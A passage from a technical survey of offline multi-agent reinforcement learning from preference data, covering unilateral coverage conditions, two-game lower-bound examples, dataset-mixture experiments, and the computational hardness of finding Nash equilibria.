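The formula must be changed to fit comparisons, which stay the same when a constant is added to all of an agent's payoffs. In a one-step game with one feature per joint action, this invariance keeps $U_D$ above a fixed level however large the dataset grows, unless the learner measures features relative to a reference outcome, as Zhu and colleagues do. A joint action then counts as covered if enough comparisons link it to the reference outcome, directly or through a chain of other outcomes. The equilibrium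 is a natural reference, and unilateral coverage then means 45 links. Since agent 3's equilibrium condition involves only agent 3's payoffs, the links to agent 3's deviations need only agent 3's labels.

Mixed equilibria require data on more joint actions than pure ones. If each of the five agents randomises over $k$ of its ten actions, unilateral coverage requires $k^5 + 5(10-k)k^4$ joint actions, which is 672 for $k=2$ and 18,750 for $k=5$. At $k=10$ it requires all 100,000, the same as uniform coverage.

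These counts overstate how much data is needed, however, because a joint action that rarely comes up need not be known precisely. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) accounts for this with a coefficient $C(\pi^*)$, the largest ratio between how often a state and joint action occur under some unilateral deviation from the equilibrium and how often they occur in the data. For a deterministic equilibrium and data spread evenly over the 46 joint actions, the coefficient is 46. For an equilibrium in which all five agents randomise evenly over all ten actions, with data spread evenly over all 100,000 joint actions, it is only 10, because a deviating agent meets each combination of the others' actions one time in 10,000, while each joint action makes up one in 100,000 of the data.

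The number of samples in Cui and Du's guarantee grows with this coefficient times the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 50 here, instead of their product. They achieve this by putting one error bar on the value of a whole joint policy. Adding up separate error bars for each joint action would ignore that independent errors partly cancel. Their learner observes rewards directly, so the result doesn't account for the data needed to infer payoffs from labels.

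### Two games that produce the same data

Zhang and colleagues use two small games to show that single-policy coverage is not enough. Agent 1 chooses up or down to maximize the payoff in the table, and agent 2 chooses left or right to minimize it.

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, agent 1 does 0.5 better by going up and agent 2 does 0.5 better by going left, whatever the other agent does, so the only Nash equilibrium is up-left. In game 2, both advantages are reversed, so the only Nash equilibrium is down-right.

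Suppose the dataset contains only these two outcomes, up-left and down-right, each half the time. Both have a payoff of 0.5 in both games, so under the Bradley-Terry model every label is a fair coin toss. The data cover the true game's equilibrium, but a learner cannot tell which game is the true one.

Any product policy it returns has some probability $p$ that agent 1 goes up and some probability $q$ that agent 2 goes left. In game 1, agent 1 could gain $0.5(1-p)$ by always going up, and agent 2 could gain $0.5(1-q)$ by always going left. In game 2 they could gain $0.5p$ and $0.5q$ by doing the opposite. The Nash gaps are therefore

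$$\mathrm{Gap}_1 = 0.5(2-p-q), \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_2 = 0.5(p+q), \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_1 + \mathrm{Gap}_2 = 1.$$

For any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the gap is 0.5 or more in at least one of the two games. One way to reach this bound is to have both agents randomise evenly, which leaves a gap of exactly 0.5 in each game.

The result carries over from games with observed rewards. A learner that observes rewards can use them to generate Bradley-Terry labels, so if single-policy coverage were enough to learn from preferences, it would also be enough to learn from rewards. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) had already ruled that out, with an example in which the data cover much more than a single policy. The example has two games with the same rewards for three of the four outcomes: 0.25 for up-left, 0.5 for up-right and 0.75 for down-right.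 The data omit only down-left, which has a reward of 0 in one game and 1 in the other. If its reward is 0, the equilibrium is up-left, and down-left is agent 1's deviation from it. If its reward is 1, the equilibrium is down-right, and down-left is agent 2's deviation. Omitting this one deviation is enough to force a gap of at least 0.25 in one of the games.

Cui and Du call unilateral coverage "minimal", meaning that no weaker condition on the data guarantees that a learner can find a Nash equilibrium in every game. Particular games may still be learnable under a weaker condition.

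A learner allowed to return a correlated policy faces the same problem. The argument from here to the end of this subsection is derived from the two examples and does not appear in either paper. In Zhang and colleagues' first game, agent 1's payoff is 0.5, plus 0.5 if agent 2 goes right, minus 0.5 if agent 1 goes down. Each agent's action contributes a separate term, so the expected payoff depends only on $p$ and $q$, not on how often up and left occur together. The gains from deviating are again $0.5(1-p)$ and $0.5(1-q)$. The same is true in the second game with the signs reversed. The CCE gaps are therefore identical to the Nash gaps above and still sum to 1, so at least one of them is at least 0.5.

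More generally, correlation is no help in any one-step two-player zero-sum game. If $u$ is agent 1's payoff and agent 2's is $-u$, the two terms of the CCE gap add up to

$$\left(\max_{a_1'} \mathbb{E}[u(a_1',a_2)] - \mathbb{E}[u]\right) + \left(\mathbb{E}[u] - \min_{a_2'} \mathbb{E}[u(a_1,a_2')]\right).$$

The value of following the policy, $\mathbb{E}[u]$, cancels out of the CCE gap. The remaining terms depend only on how often each agent plays each of its actions, so the gap equals the Nash gap of the product policy with the same frequencies. Cui and Du's lower bound of 0.25 therefore also applies to CCEs. Counting negative terms as zero could only raise the CCE gap, so neither bound depends on that choice.

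### Why unilateral coverage is enough

With unilateral coverage, Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner can find an approximate Nash equilibrium from comparisons alone. They adapt an algorithm from Cui and Du's work on games with many agents. With $\underline V_i^{\pi}$ for the pessimistic estimate of agent $i$'s value under $\pi$ and $\overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$ for the optimistic estimate of its best deviation, the estimated gap is

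$$\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}} - \underline V_i^{\pi}\right),$$

and the learner returns the policy $\hat\pi$ for which it is smallest. Finding that policy can be a very hard computation, but the statistical argument takes only one line:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \le \widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\hat\pi) \le \widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi^*) \le \mathrm{Gap}(\pi^*) + \text{(estimation error at } \pi^* \text{)}.$$

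The first inequality holds because the estimate is, with high probability, an upper bound on the true gap, and the second because $\hat\pi$ minimises it. Since $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium, its own gap is zero, and only the estimation error is left. That error concerns the value of $\pi^*$ and the value of each agent's best deviation from it, which are the policies that unilateral coverage takes in. The resulting bound is

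$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \le 4n \max_{i,\pi_i} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i}}\left[C_P \sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\psi(s_h,a_h)\|_{(M^P_h)^{-1}} + C_r \sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\bar\psi_h(s_h,a_h)\|_{(M^r)^{-1}}\right].$$

Up to logarithmic factors, $C_P$ is of order $dH$ and $C_r$ is of order $\sqrt{dH}$. (The printed theorem has 4 where it should have $4n$, because the proof sums one error per agent.) The reward part needs the reference outcome described above. Without that reference, the reward part does not shrink in the simplest games.

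If the game has several equilibria, good coverage of any one of them is enough. The learner does not need to be told which one the data cover, and $\hat\pi$ may be a different one. The minimisation is unlikely to select a policy that the data cover badly, because wide error bars raise its estimated gap.

Not every deviation needs the same amount of data. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, sharpen the bound by observing that a clearly bad deviation only has to be ruled out. Their example is a zero-sum game with three actions per agent:

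| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Centre | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The agent choosing rows wants a high payoff, and the agent choosing columns wants a low one. (The paper states the roles the other way round, but top-left is an equilibrium only under this reading.) Each of the four deviations from top-left leaves the deviating agent worse off by 0.25. Suppose the equilibrium makes up a share $p_1$ of the data and each deviation a much smaller share $p_2$. A guarantee based on plain unilateral coverage requires about $1/(p_2\varepsilon^2)$ samples to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$. The sharper guarantee requires about $\max\{1/p_2,\, 1/(p_1\varepsilon^2)\}$, because the learner can discard the deviations after seeing each a moderate number of times. With $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means 20,000 samples instead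 of a million, leaving out constants and logarithms. When a deviation is nearly as good as the equilibrium, most of this reduction disappears.

### Whether a CCE needs less data

The one-line argument does not require $\pi^*$ to be a product policy. If the learner searches over correlated policies and the data cover some CCE and the deviations from it, the output has a small CCE gap. Zhang, Bai and Jiang prove this for observed rewards, in a form that also applies to Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria. Their theorem compares the output with any policy in the class that the learner searches, so the comparison can be with whichever CCE the data cover best.

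In principle, this makes the CCE target less demanding. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so data that cover a Nash equilibrium and its deviations are sufficient for either target, while other data may be sufficient only for a CCE. Nika and colleagues nevertheless assume unilateral coverage of a Nash equilibrium for both targets, with constants that also account for corrupted data.

The data must cover the deviations from every joint action that the CCE uses, so how much it can leave out depends on which joint actions those are. In Chicken, the pure Nash equilibrium in which agent 1 dares and agent 2 yields needs data on three of the four outcomes: the equilibrium itself, both agents yielding, and both daring. The signal with the highest total payoff needs all four, so a designer who wants it has to collect more data than one who accepts a pure equilibrium.

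With more agents, correlation can reduce the number of joint actions the data must cover. Suppose all five agents follow a shared signal and play either their first actions or their second actions together. If one agent deviates, the other four still match each other, so the data must cover twice 46, or 92, joint actions. If the agents randomised independently over the same two actions, the count would be 672. The correlated signal reduces the count only if neither of its two joint actions is a Nash equilibrium by itself, because otherwise 46 would be enough.

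In some games, the data are also enough to find a CCE but not a Nash equilibrium. The following example is a variant of Chicken made for this report, not taken from the papers. Each driver has a third option, a detour, which pays 5 if the other driver yields or dares. A driver that stays on the road while the other takes the detour earns the same as if the other had yielded. Agent 1's payoffs are below, and agent 2's mirror them.

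| Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 dares | Agent 2 detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 yields | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent 1 dares | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Agent 1 detours | 5 | 5 | 5 or 10 |

The data cover eight of the nine outcomes perfectly but omit the one in which both drivers detour. That outcome may pay each driver 5 or 10. If it pays 5, the game has three Nash equilibria: either driver dares while the other detours, or each driver dares with probability 2/7 and detours otherwise. If it pays 10, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to detour. Because the two games share no Nash equilibrium, no learner can guarantee a gap smaller than a certain positive number.

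Each driver still earns 5.25 under the old signal, which puts weight 1/2 on both yielding and 1/4 on each outcome in which one driver dares. Committing to yield or to dare still earns no more than that, and committing to detour would earn 5. The signal is a CCE in both games because a driver that deviates to the detour never meets the other driver there. A learner with the CCE target can therefore find the signal without data on the missing outcome.

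The example requires the agents to commit before they see their recommendations. A driver who has already been told to yield expects $14/3$ and would rather take the detour for 5. The saving is real, but it comes from the weakness of the CCE condition, and someone would have to make sure that the agents commit. In zero-sum games there is no such saving because the values cancel, as shown earlier. In other games the saving depends on payoffs that the designer doesn't yet know when planning the data collection, so it is hard to rely on.

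### Dataset mixtures in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage on the four tasks from their smoothing experiments. They trained expert agents by ordinary reinforcement learning and kept early versions as "rookies". They recorded play by all experts, by all rookies, by agents all acting at random, and by one rookie among experts, which supplies the unilateral deviations. Each dataset mixed these four kinds of play in fixed proportions. It contained 38,400 trajectories for each of the three particle tasks (Spread, Tag and Reference) or 960 for Overcooked, and ten times as many pairs as trajectories. The labels again came from the Bradley-Terry model.

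The learner fitted a neural reward model to the labels and trained a second network to imitate the behaviour in the data. It then maximised the learned rewards plus a penalty, $\beta \log \pi_b(s,a)$, for joint actions to which the imitation network $\pi_b$ gave low probability. The penalty is a practical substitute for pessimistic estimates. The table gives average returns, with the spread after the ± sign. It lists the proportions in the order expert, one rookie among experts, rookie, random.

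| Mixture | Proportions | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 ± 0.54 | −18.89 ± 0.60 | 238.9 ± 3.5 |
| With unilateral data | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 ± 0.44 | −18.80 ± 0.63 | 221.8 ± 26.7 |
| Expert plus random | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 ± 0.54 | −18.80 ± 0.44 | 35.3 ± 55.2 |
| Expert only | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 ± 0.57 | −28.97 ± 2.89 | 3.4 ± 7.2 |

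Overcooked, in which two agents cook and serve dishes together, fits the theory best. Changing a quarter of the data from all-expert play to play with one rookie raised the return from 35.3 to 221.8. In Reference, adding random play to expert play made a large difference, but then adding unilateral data made none. In Spread, the simplest task, the mixture hardly mattered. The opposite happened in Tag, where the diversified mixture reached about 29, while two mixtures with more expert play reached about 36 and 37. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the predators' need for precise movements, which only expert play demonstrates.

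The Overcooked result held with one of the two other algorithms tested. A multi-agent version of batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps to actions that are common in the data, scored 239.3, 215.0, 50.3 and 1.1 on the four mixtures. A version of implicit Q-learning scored 16.6 on the diversified mixture and zero on the rest, so its results are little evidence about coverage. In Spread with four to seven agents, data with unilateral deviations gave slightly better returns than expert data every time, but with seven agents, acting at random gave better returns than training on either dataset.

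The matrix $M^r$ plausibly explains why expert-only data fails. Expert trajectories resemble each other, so the differences between their features are small and the reward model can learn little from comparing them. In Reference, the mean squared error of the standardised learned reward was 2.33 with expert-only data and between 1.09 and 1.19 with the other mixtures. A reward unrelated to the true one would have an error of 2. In Overcooked, however, the expert-only reward model had the lowest error of the four, 1.72, and the worst return. Zhang and colleagues consider the error a poor guide there, since a model that rewards cooking a dish instead of serving it ranks trajectories almost correctly but still has an error of 2.

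The penalty for unusual actions mattered at least as much as the mixture. With the diversified data, Overcooked agents scored 0 without the penalty, 149.5 at $\beta = 1$ and 238.9 at $\beta = 10$. They may therefore have learned largely to copy the data. Copying cannot fully explain the scores, though, because agents trained on the expert-only dataset should then have done best.

The experiments test the theory only loosely, for two reasons. First, random play gives every joint action some probability in the states it reaches, so "expert plus random" covers some deviations, and the second and third mixtures differ only in degree. Second, a rookie is only one kind of deviating agent, while the theorem requires coverage of all kinds.

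A more important limitation is that these returns, like those in the smoothing experiments, measure teamwork rather than the gap. In Tag, the prey followed a fixed policy, which turned the contest into a cooperative task for the predators. To measure the gap, one would freeze all but one of the learned policies, train the remaining agent against them and record how much it gains. The published results do not include such a test, so they support using varied data but do not show that unilateral data bring agents closer to either kind of equilibrium.

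### Collecting data for an unknown equilibrium

Unilateral coverage is awkward to use because it refers to an equilibrium that nobody has found yet. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call the condition "conceptually circular". They ask instead for coverage of a known reference policy and of the unilateral deviations from it. A designer can check this coverage against the data.

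Data that cover the reference policy can be sufficient if the game is changed to penalize each agent for departing from that policy. The penalty is $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the agent's policy is from its reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best response under this penalty makes no action more than $e^{\eta}$ times as likely as the reference does. All $n$ agents together can therefore raise the probability of a joint action by at most a factor of $e^{\eta n}$, so data that cover the reference policy also cover the new equilibrium up to that factor. For five agents, the factor is about 150 at $\eta = 1$ and about 70 billion at $\eta = 5$. The method suits agents that should stay close to a trusted reference, but its guarantee becomes useless as $\eta$ grows and the penalty weakens.

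The coverage condition is the same for both targets, but the guarantees differ. With $N$ samples, Chen and Zhang bound the Nash gap of the penalised game by a term of order $1/N$ and the CCE gap by one of order $1/\sqrt N$, plus an optimisation error. The faster rate depends on the agents' policies being independent, which makes the leading estimation errors cancel. This ordering is unusual because a CCE is normally the easier target. It doesn't show that a CCE needs more data, since both results are upper bounds for particular algorithms, and the Nash algorithm assumes that someone can solve for the equilibrium exactly. The analysis covers one-step games with observed rewards, and nobody appears to have extended it to comparisons.

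If the agents can still act while learning, the learner can request the comparisons it lacks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own teacher, which may be a person or an automated rule. In the idealised version of the method, the learner changes one agent's policy at a time, and that agent's teacher compares the result with the current joint policy. The learner keeps the change if the teacher prefers it and stops when no teacher prefers any change. The comparisons it collects are exactly those between the current joint policy and unilateral deviations from it, so the data need not be chosen in advance to cover a particular equilibrium.

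The procedure could run forever in a game with opposed interests. In matching pennies, one agent wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always prefers to switch. Mu and colleagues assume that a true global reward for the task underlies the teachers' judgements, which makes such cycles less of a concern. For language models that work together, *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) also gathers comparisons during training, on the grounds that sparse or poorly covered regions of a stored dataset may not guide the models towards good cooperation.

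Other recent papers take the importance of deviations as given and apply it to different problems. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) uses data on unilateral replacements to choose how complex a model of the game to fit to a log of past play. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) studies which datasets suffice when agents form groups. It distinguishes data that include how much an agent values each partner from data that include only the agent's overall utility. Trajectory comparisons are closer to the second kind, since a label reflects only an agent's total reward. These papers extend the theory, but no one seems to have repeated the mixture experiments and measured the gap yet.

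## Computing a Nash equilibrium from the learned payoffs

A learner with unilateral coverage can find an approximate Nash equilibrium by returning the product policy with the smallest estimated gap. Calculating this estimate for a single policy is routine, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the policy that minimises it in general games, even when the payoffs are known exactly.

### The estimated gap, step by step

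Fix a product policy $\pi$. For each agent $i$, the learner needs a low estimate of what the agent earns under $\pi$ and a high estimate of the most it could earn while the others keep to $\pi_{-i}$. Both come from backward induction, which starts from a value of zero after the last step and works towards the first. In slightly simplified form, Zhang and colleagues compute the low estimate as

$$\underline Q_{i,h}(s,a) = \underline r_{i,h}(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb E}\left[\underline V_{i,h+1}(s') \mid s,a\right] - C_P\,\|\psi(s,a)\|_{(M^P_h)^{-1}},$$

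$$\underline V_{i,h}(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\,\underline Q_{i,h}(s,a).$$

Here $\underline r_{i,h}$ is the lowest reward in the agent's confidence set, $\hat{\mathbb E}$ is the average that a regression on the recorded transitions predicts, and the last term is the error bar on that prediction. For the high estimate, the learner takes the highest reward $\overline r_{i,h}$, adds the error bar instead of subtracting it, and lets agent $i$ choose its best action at every state:

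$$\overline Q_{i,h}(s,a) = \overline r_{i,h}(s,a) + \hat{\mathbb E}\left[\overline V_{i,h+1}(s') \mid s,a\right] + C_P\,\|\psi(s,a)\|_{(M^P_h)^{-1}},$$

$$\overline V_{i,h}(s) = \max_{a_i} \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i,h}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,\overline Q_{i,h}(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The learner also clips both estimates to the range of totals possible in the game. At the initial state $s_1$, the difference $\overline V_{i,1}(s_1) - \underline V_{i,1}(s_1)$ is agent $i$'s term in the estimated gap.

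With a single agent, offline methods normally use only low estimates. Cui and Du, who devised the procedure for observed rewards, believed that no earlier offline algorithm had used optimism, meaning high estimates. Optimism is needed in a game because a low estimate would make a deviation look unprofitable just because the data contain little about it. Maximizing over single actions is still enough when one error bar covers a whole joint policy, as in Cui and Du's method. That error bar is convex in the agent's own probabilities, so no mixture of actions can have a higher optimistic value than the best single action.

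### A run on Chicken

Chicken has one step, so the backward induction needs only one round of averages and maxima. Suppose the learner uses the crash as its reference outcome, sets its payoff to 0, and infers the intervals below from the comparisons. Few comparisons involve the outcome in which only agent 2 dares, so the intervals for that outcome are wide.

| Outcome | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
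|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 5.8 to 6.2 | 5.8 to 6.2 |
| Only agent 1 dares | 6.8 to 7.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Only agent 2 dares | 0 to 4 | 5 to 9 |
| Both dare | 0 | 0 |

For mutual yielding, agent 1's low estimate is 5.8. If agent 2 still yields, agent 1 could get up to 6.2 by yielding or 7.2 by daring, so its term is $7.2 - 5.8 = 1.4$. Agent 2 could get up to 9 by daring, so its term is $9 - 5.8 = 3.2$. The estimated gap is the sum, 4.6.

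| Policy | Agent 1's term | Agent 2's term | Estimated gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 1.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Only agent 1 dares | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 dares | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Both dare | 4 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 4 |
| Each dares with probability 1/3 | 1.38 | 1.91 | 3.29 | 0 |

The learner chooses the policy in which agent 1 dares and agent 2 yields, because every other product policy has an estimated gap of at least 0.8. The other two Nash equilibria satisfy the definition equally well, but the learner does not choose them because both assign probability to the poorly covered outcome.

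The estimated gap of 0.8 is more cautious than the data require. For any payoffs within these intervals, yielding would lower agent 1's payoff from at least 6.8 to at most 6.2, and daring would lower agent 2's from at least 1.8 to 0. The policy is therefore an exact equilibrium if the intervals are right. The estimated gap is positive because the high estimate counts the action an agent already plays as a possible deviation and values it at the top of its interval, while the low estimate values the same action at the bottom. A positive estimated gap is therefore not evidence that any agent would gain by deviating.

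### Why the search is impractical

Trying every probability in steps of 0.1 in Chicken means checking 121 policies. The number is far larger in a Markov game with three agents, three actions each, five states and four steps. A deterministic policy for one agent specifies an action for each of 20 combinations of state and step, so each agent has $3^{20}$ such policies, or about 3.5 billion. The three agents together have $3^{60}$ combinations of policies, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need more than a trillion years. Even that search could fail, because some games have no equilibrium in deterministic policies. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, the number of product policies rises to about $10^{109}$.

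Nika and colleagues write their Nash algorithm as a loop over all product policies. There are infinitely many of these once agents can randomise, so the loop defines an answer but isn't a practical way to compute it. They call the computation intractable, and Zhang and colleagues say their own algorithm is not computationally efficient.

A learner could try to avoid the loop by choosing the policy one state at a time, from the last step backwards. The example would then require solving only 20 stage games with 27 joint actions each, which is feasible. But the guarantee under unilateral coverage depends on comparing the output with one covered equilibrium of the whole game. Picking a different equilibrium at a late step changes the payoffs of the earlier stage games, and the data may not cover the equilibria of those changed games. This method is safe under uniform coverage, but the learner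 still has to find a Nash equilibrium of each stage game.

### Hardness with known payoffs

Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, even for a one-step game with two agents. By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that finding one therefore cannot be NP-complete, which is the usual sign of a hard problem. The problem belongs to a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution by a parity argument.

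The standard PPAD problem concerns a directed graph too large to write out, in which each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist, but the path may be exponentially long, and no one knows a fast way to skip ahead. A PPAD problem is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

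Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with four agents. Their proof constructs games whose equilibria encode the fixed points of a function. Their result allows an exponentially small error because equilibria with three or more agents can require irrational probabilities. Chen, Deng and Teng recount this result in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) and extend it to two agents. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the two-agent problem remains PPAD-complete even when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the number of actions.

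Errors in the learned payoffs make an exact equilibrium of the estimated game only approximate in the true one, so there is little point in computing it to many decimal places. The most relevant problem is therefore finding an approximate equilibrium with a fixed error. With two agents and $n$ actions each, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta does this in time $n^{O(\log n)}$. In some approximate equilibrium, each agent randomises evenly over a short list of actions, so the algorithm can find one by trying all such lists.

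Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that a running time of roughly $n^{\log_2 n}$ for $n$ actions is nearly the best possible for some fixed error, assuming that the standard PPAD problem takes exponential time. Ignoring constants, this is about 65,000 steps for 16 actions and about $10^{30}$ for 1,024. With many agents, the problem is PPAD-complete even for a fixed error.

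These results are conditional, because nobody has proved that PPAD problems are hard. They also concern the worst case, so a fast algorithm may exist for a particular game or family of games. With two agents and ten actions each, a computer can try every pair of action sets over which the agents might randomise, solving a small linear program for each of the roughly one million pairs. Collecting more comparison data cannot remove the difficulty, because the hardness results assume that the payoffs are known.

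### Many agents and private payoffs

Payoffs are also harder to learn when there are many agents. With 30 agents and two actions each, a one-step game has more than a billion joint actions. Suppose an algorithm can query any joint action and receive every agent's payoff. Babichenko proved in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) that the number of queries needed to find an approximate equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents, even if the algorithm randomises. His result concerns well-supported equilibria, in which every action that an agent uses must be nearly optimal. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) credits later papers with a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(n)}$ queries for ordinary approximate equilibria of games with $n$ agents.

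The bound also applies to comparisons, because an algorithm can generate each Bradley-Terry label from two payoff queries. It is of little use for games with two agents, because the full payoff table has only $N^2$ entries when each agent has $N$ actions.

The query bound is compatible with Cui and Du's guarantee, in which the number of samples grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. Cui and Du point out that the coverage assumption provides information about where the equilibrium lies. Without that information, the coverage coefficient is larger, so more data is needed. In the earlier example of five agents with a deterministic equilibrium, spreading the data evenly over all joint actions would raise the coefficient from 46 to 100,000.

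If separate owners keep their payoffs private, the agents also have to exchange information. Hart and Mansour's *How long to equilibrium?* (2010) proved that when each agent initially knows only its own payoffs, the number of bits they must exchange to reach a pure or exact mixed Nash equilibrium can be exponential in the number of agents. Babichenko and Rubinstein's *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) extends this bound to approximate equilibria, even if a small share of the agents may act arbitrarily. A central learner that holds every agent's labels does not need this exchange, but it still has to compute the equilibrium.

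A related limit applies to agents that keep adjusting as they play. A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent's adjustments do not depend on the other agents' payoff functions. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled dynamics do not lead to Nash equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule is certain to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even when the equilibrium is unique. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that keep no memory of past play, as Garrido-Merchán stresses.

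The theorem doesn't apply to agents that remember past rounds and experiment at random. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach a pure equilibrium almost surely in any game that has one. In their rule, an agent repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and that action was a best response. Otherwise, it picks an action at random. This is close to random search, so it can take a very long time with many agents.

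Learning rules with extra internal state can also reach Nash equilibria in some games where simpler rules fail. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes earlier work in which agents that anticipate each other's moves learn the mixed equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample. It also reports that, for each game in a broader class, some rule converges from starting points near the equilibrium. This is a weaker result than a single rule that converges in every game from any starting point.

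### Zero-sum games

With two agents whose payoffs are opposite, a Nash equilibrium is easy to compute. If $u$ is agent 1's payoff, agent 1 can find its equilibrium probabilities $p$ by solving the linear program

$$\max_{p,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a_1} p(a_1)\,u(a_1,a_2) \ge v \;\text{ for every } a_2.$$

Agent 1 maximises the payoff it can guarantee whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 does the same for its own payoff. The two resulting policies always form an equilibrium, so searching over pairs of policies is unnecessary.

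Cui and Du turn this into an efficient offline algorithm that works backwards through the states. At each state, agent 1 maximises a low estimate of its payoff in the worst case over agent 2's actions, and agent 2 minimises a high estimate of agent 1's payoff in the worst case over agent 1's actions. Their error bar makes the problem nonlinear but still convex, and the worst case involves only the other agent's single actions, so ordinary gradient steps solve it. If the agents have $A$ and $B$ actions, the number of samples needed grows with $A + B$, compared with $AB$ for an earlier method.

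Even in a zero-sum game, separate regressions on the two agents' preference labels will rarely produce exactly opposite payoffs. If the game is known to be zero-sum, the learner can reverse agent 2's labels and fit one reward to both sets, provided that both agents' labels are equally noisy. Language-model preference games, discussed later, are also zero-sum.

Adding a third agent removes the computational advantage of zero-sum games. Any two-agent game becomes zero-sum if a third agent with no choices receives the payoff that brings the total to zero, so three-agent zero-sum games are as hard as general two-agent games. Garrido-Merchán notes an exception, due to Cai and Daskalakis. An equilibrium can again be computed in polynomial time if the payoffs split into separate interactions between pairs of agents and sum to zero overall.

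### Common and potential payoffs

When all agents share one payoff, as in O-MAPL's cooperative games, the joint policy that maximises that payoff is a Nash equilibrium. The learner can then treat the team as one agent that chooses joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Potential games extend this idea to agents with different payoffs. They have a single function $\Phi$ that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action:

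$$u_i(a_i',a_{-i}) - u_i(a) = \Phi(a_i',a_{-i}) - \Phi(a).$$

Any joint action that maximises the potential $\Phi$ is a Nash equilibrium. Chicken is a potential game, with $\Phi$ equal to 0 if both yield, 1 if exactly one dares and $-1$ if both dare. The two maxima of $\Phi$ are the two pure equilibria. Mutual yielding has the highest total payoff but does not maximise $\Phi$.

In a one-step potential game, agents can reach a pure equilibrium by switching one at a time to better actions, because each switch raises $\Phi$. This may take exponentially many switches in some large games. When the payoffs are learned and every estimate is accurate to within $\delta$, an estimated gain is off by at most $2\delta$, so an agent that switches only when its estimated gain exceeds $2\delta$ always gains in the true game. Each switch then raises the true potential, so the process must end, and at that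 point no agent can gain more than $4\delta$ by switching.

The practical preference-based methods described so far mostly rely on a common payoff. Bui and colleagues assume a shared reward from the start, and Mu and colleagues assume a global reward behind the separate teachers' judgements. Zhang and colleagues learn a reward for each agent but then train the team on the sum. They use a value-decomposition network, which represents the team's long-run value as

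$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,a_i).$$

Each agent can then maximise its own term, and the resulting actions maximise the sum. Five agents with ten actions each compare 50 numbers instead of 100,000.

The additive formula that makes this saving possible cannot represent a need to coordinate. If two agents earn 1 for choosing the same side and 0 otherwise, the best additive fit to evenly spread data is 0.5 for every joint action, so the agents learn nothing about matching. Partial observation is another obstacle. Garrido-Merchán notes that when agents must act on separate observations, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best joint policy in every case, even with a shared reward.

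Training on the summed reward also changes the game unless the agents share the same interests. The joint policy that maximises the sum is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which every agent receives the whole sum. In Chicken, this training would favour mutual yielding, which has a Nash gap of 2 in the original game.

### Heuristics and best-response checks

Outside the tractable classes, developers use methods that often work but come without a general guarantee. In independent gradient learning, each agent adjusts the parameters $\theta_i$ of its own policy to raise its own value, as if the others were a fixed part of the environment:

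$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_i} V_i^{\pi}.$$

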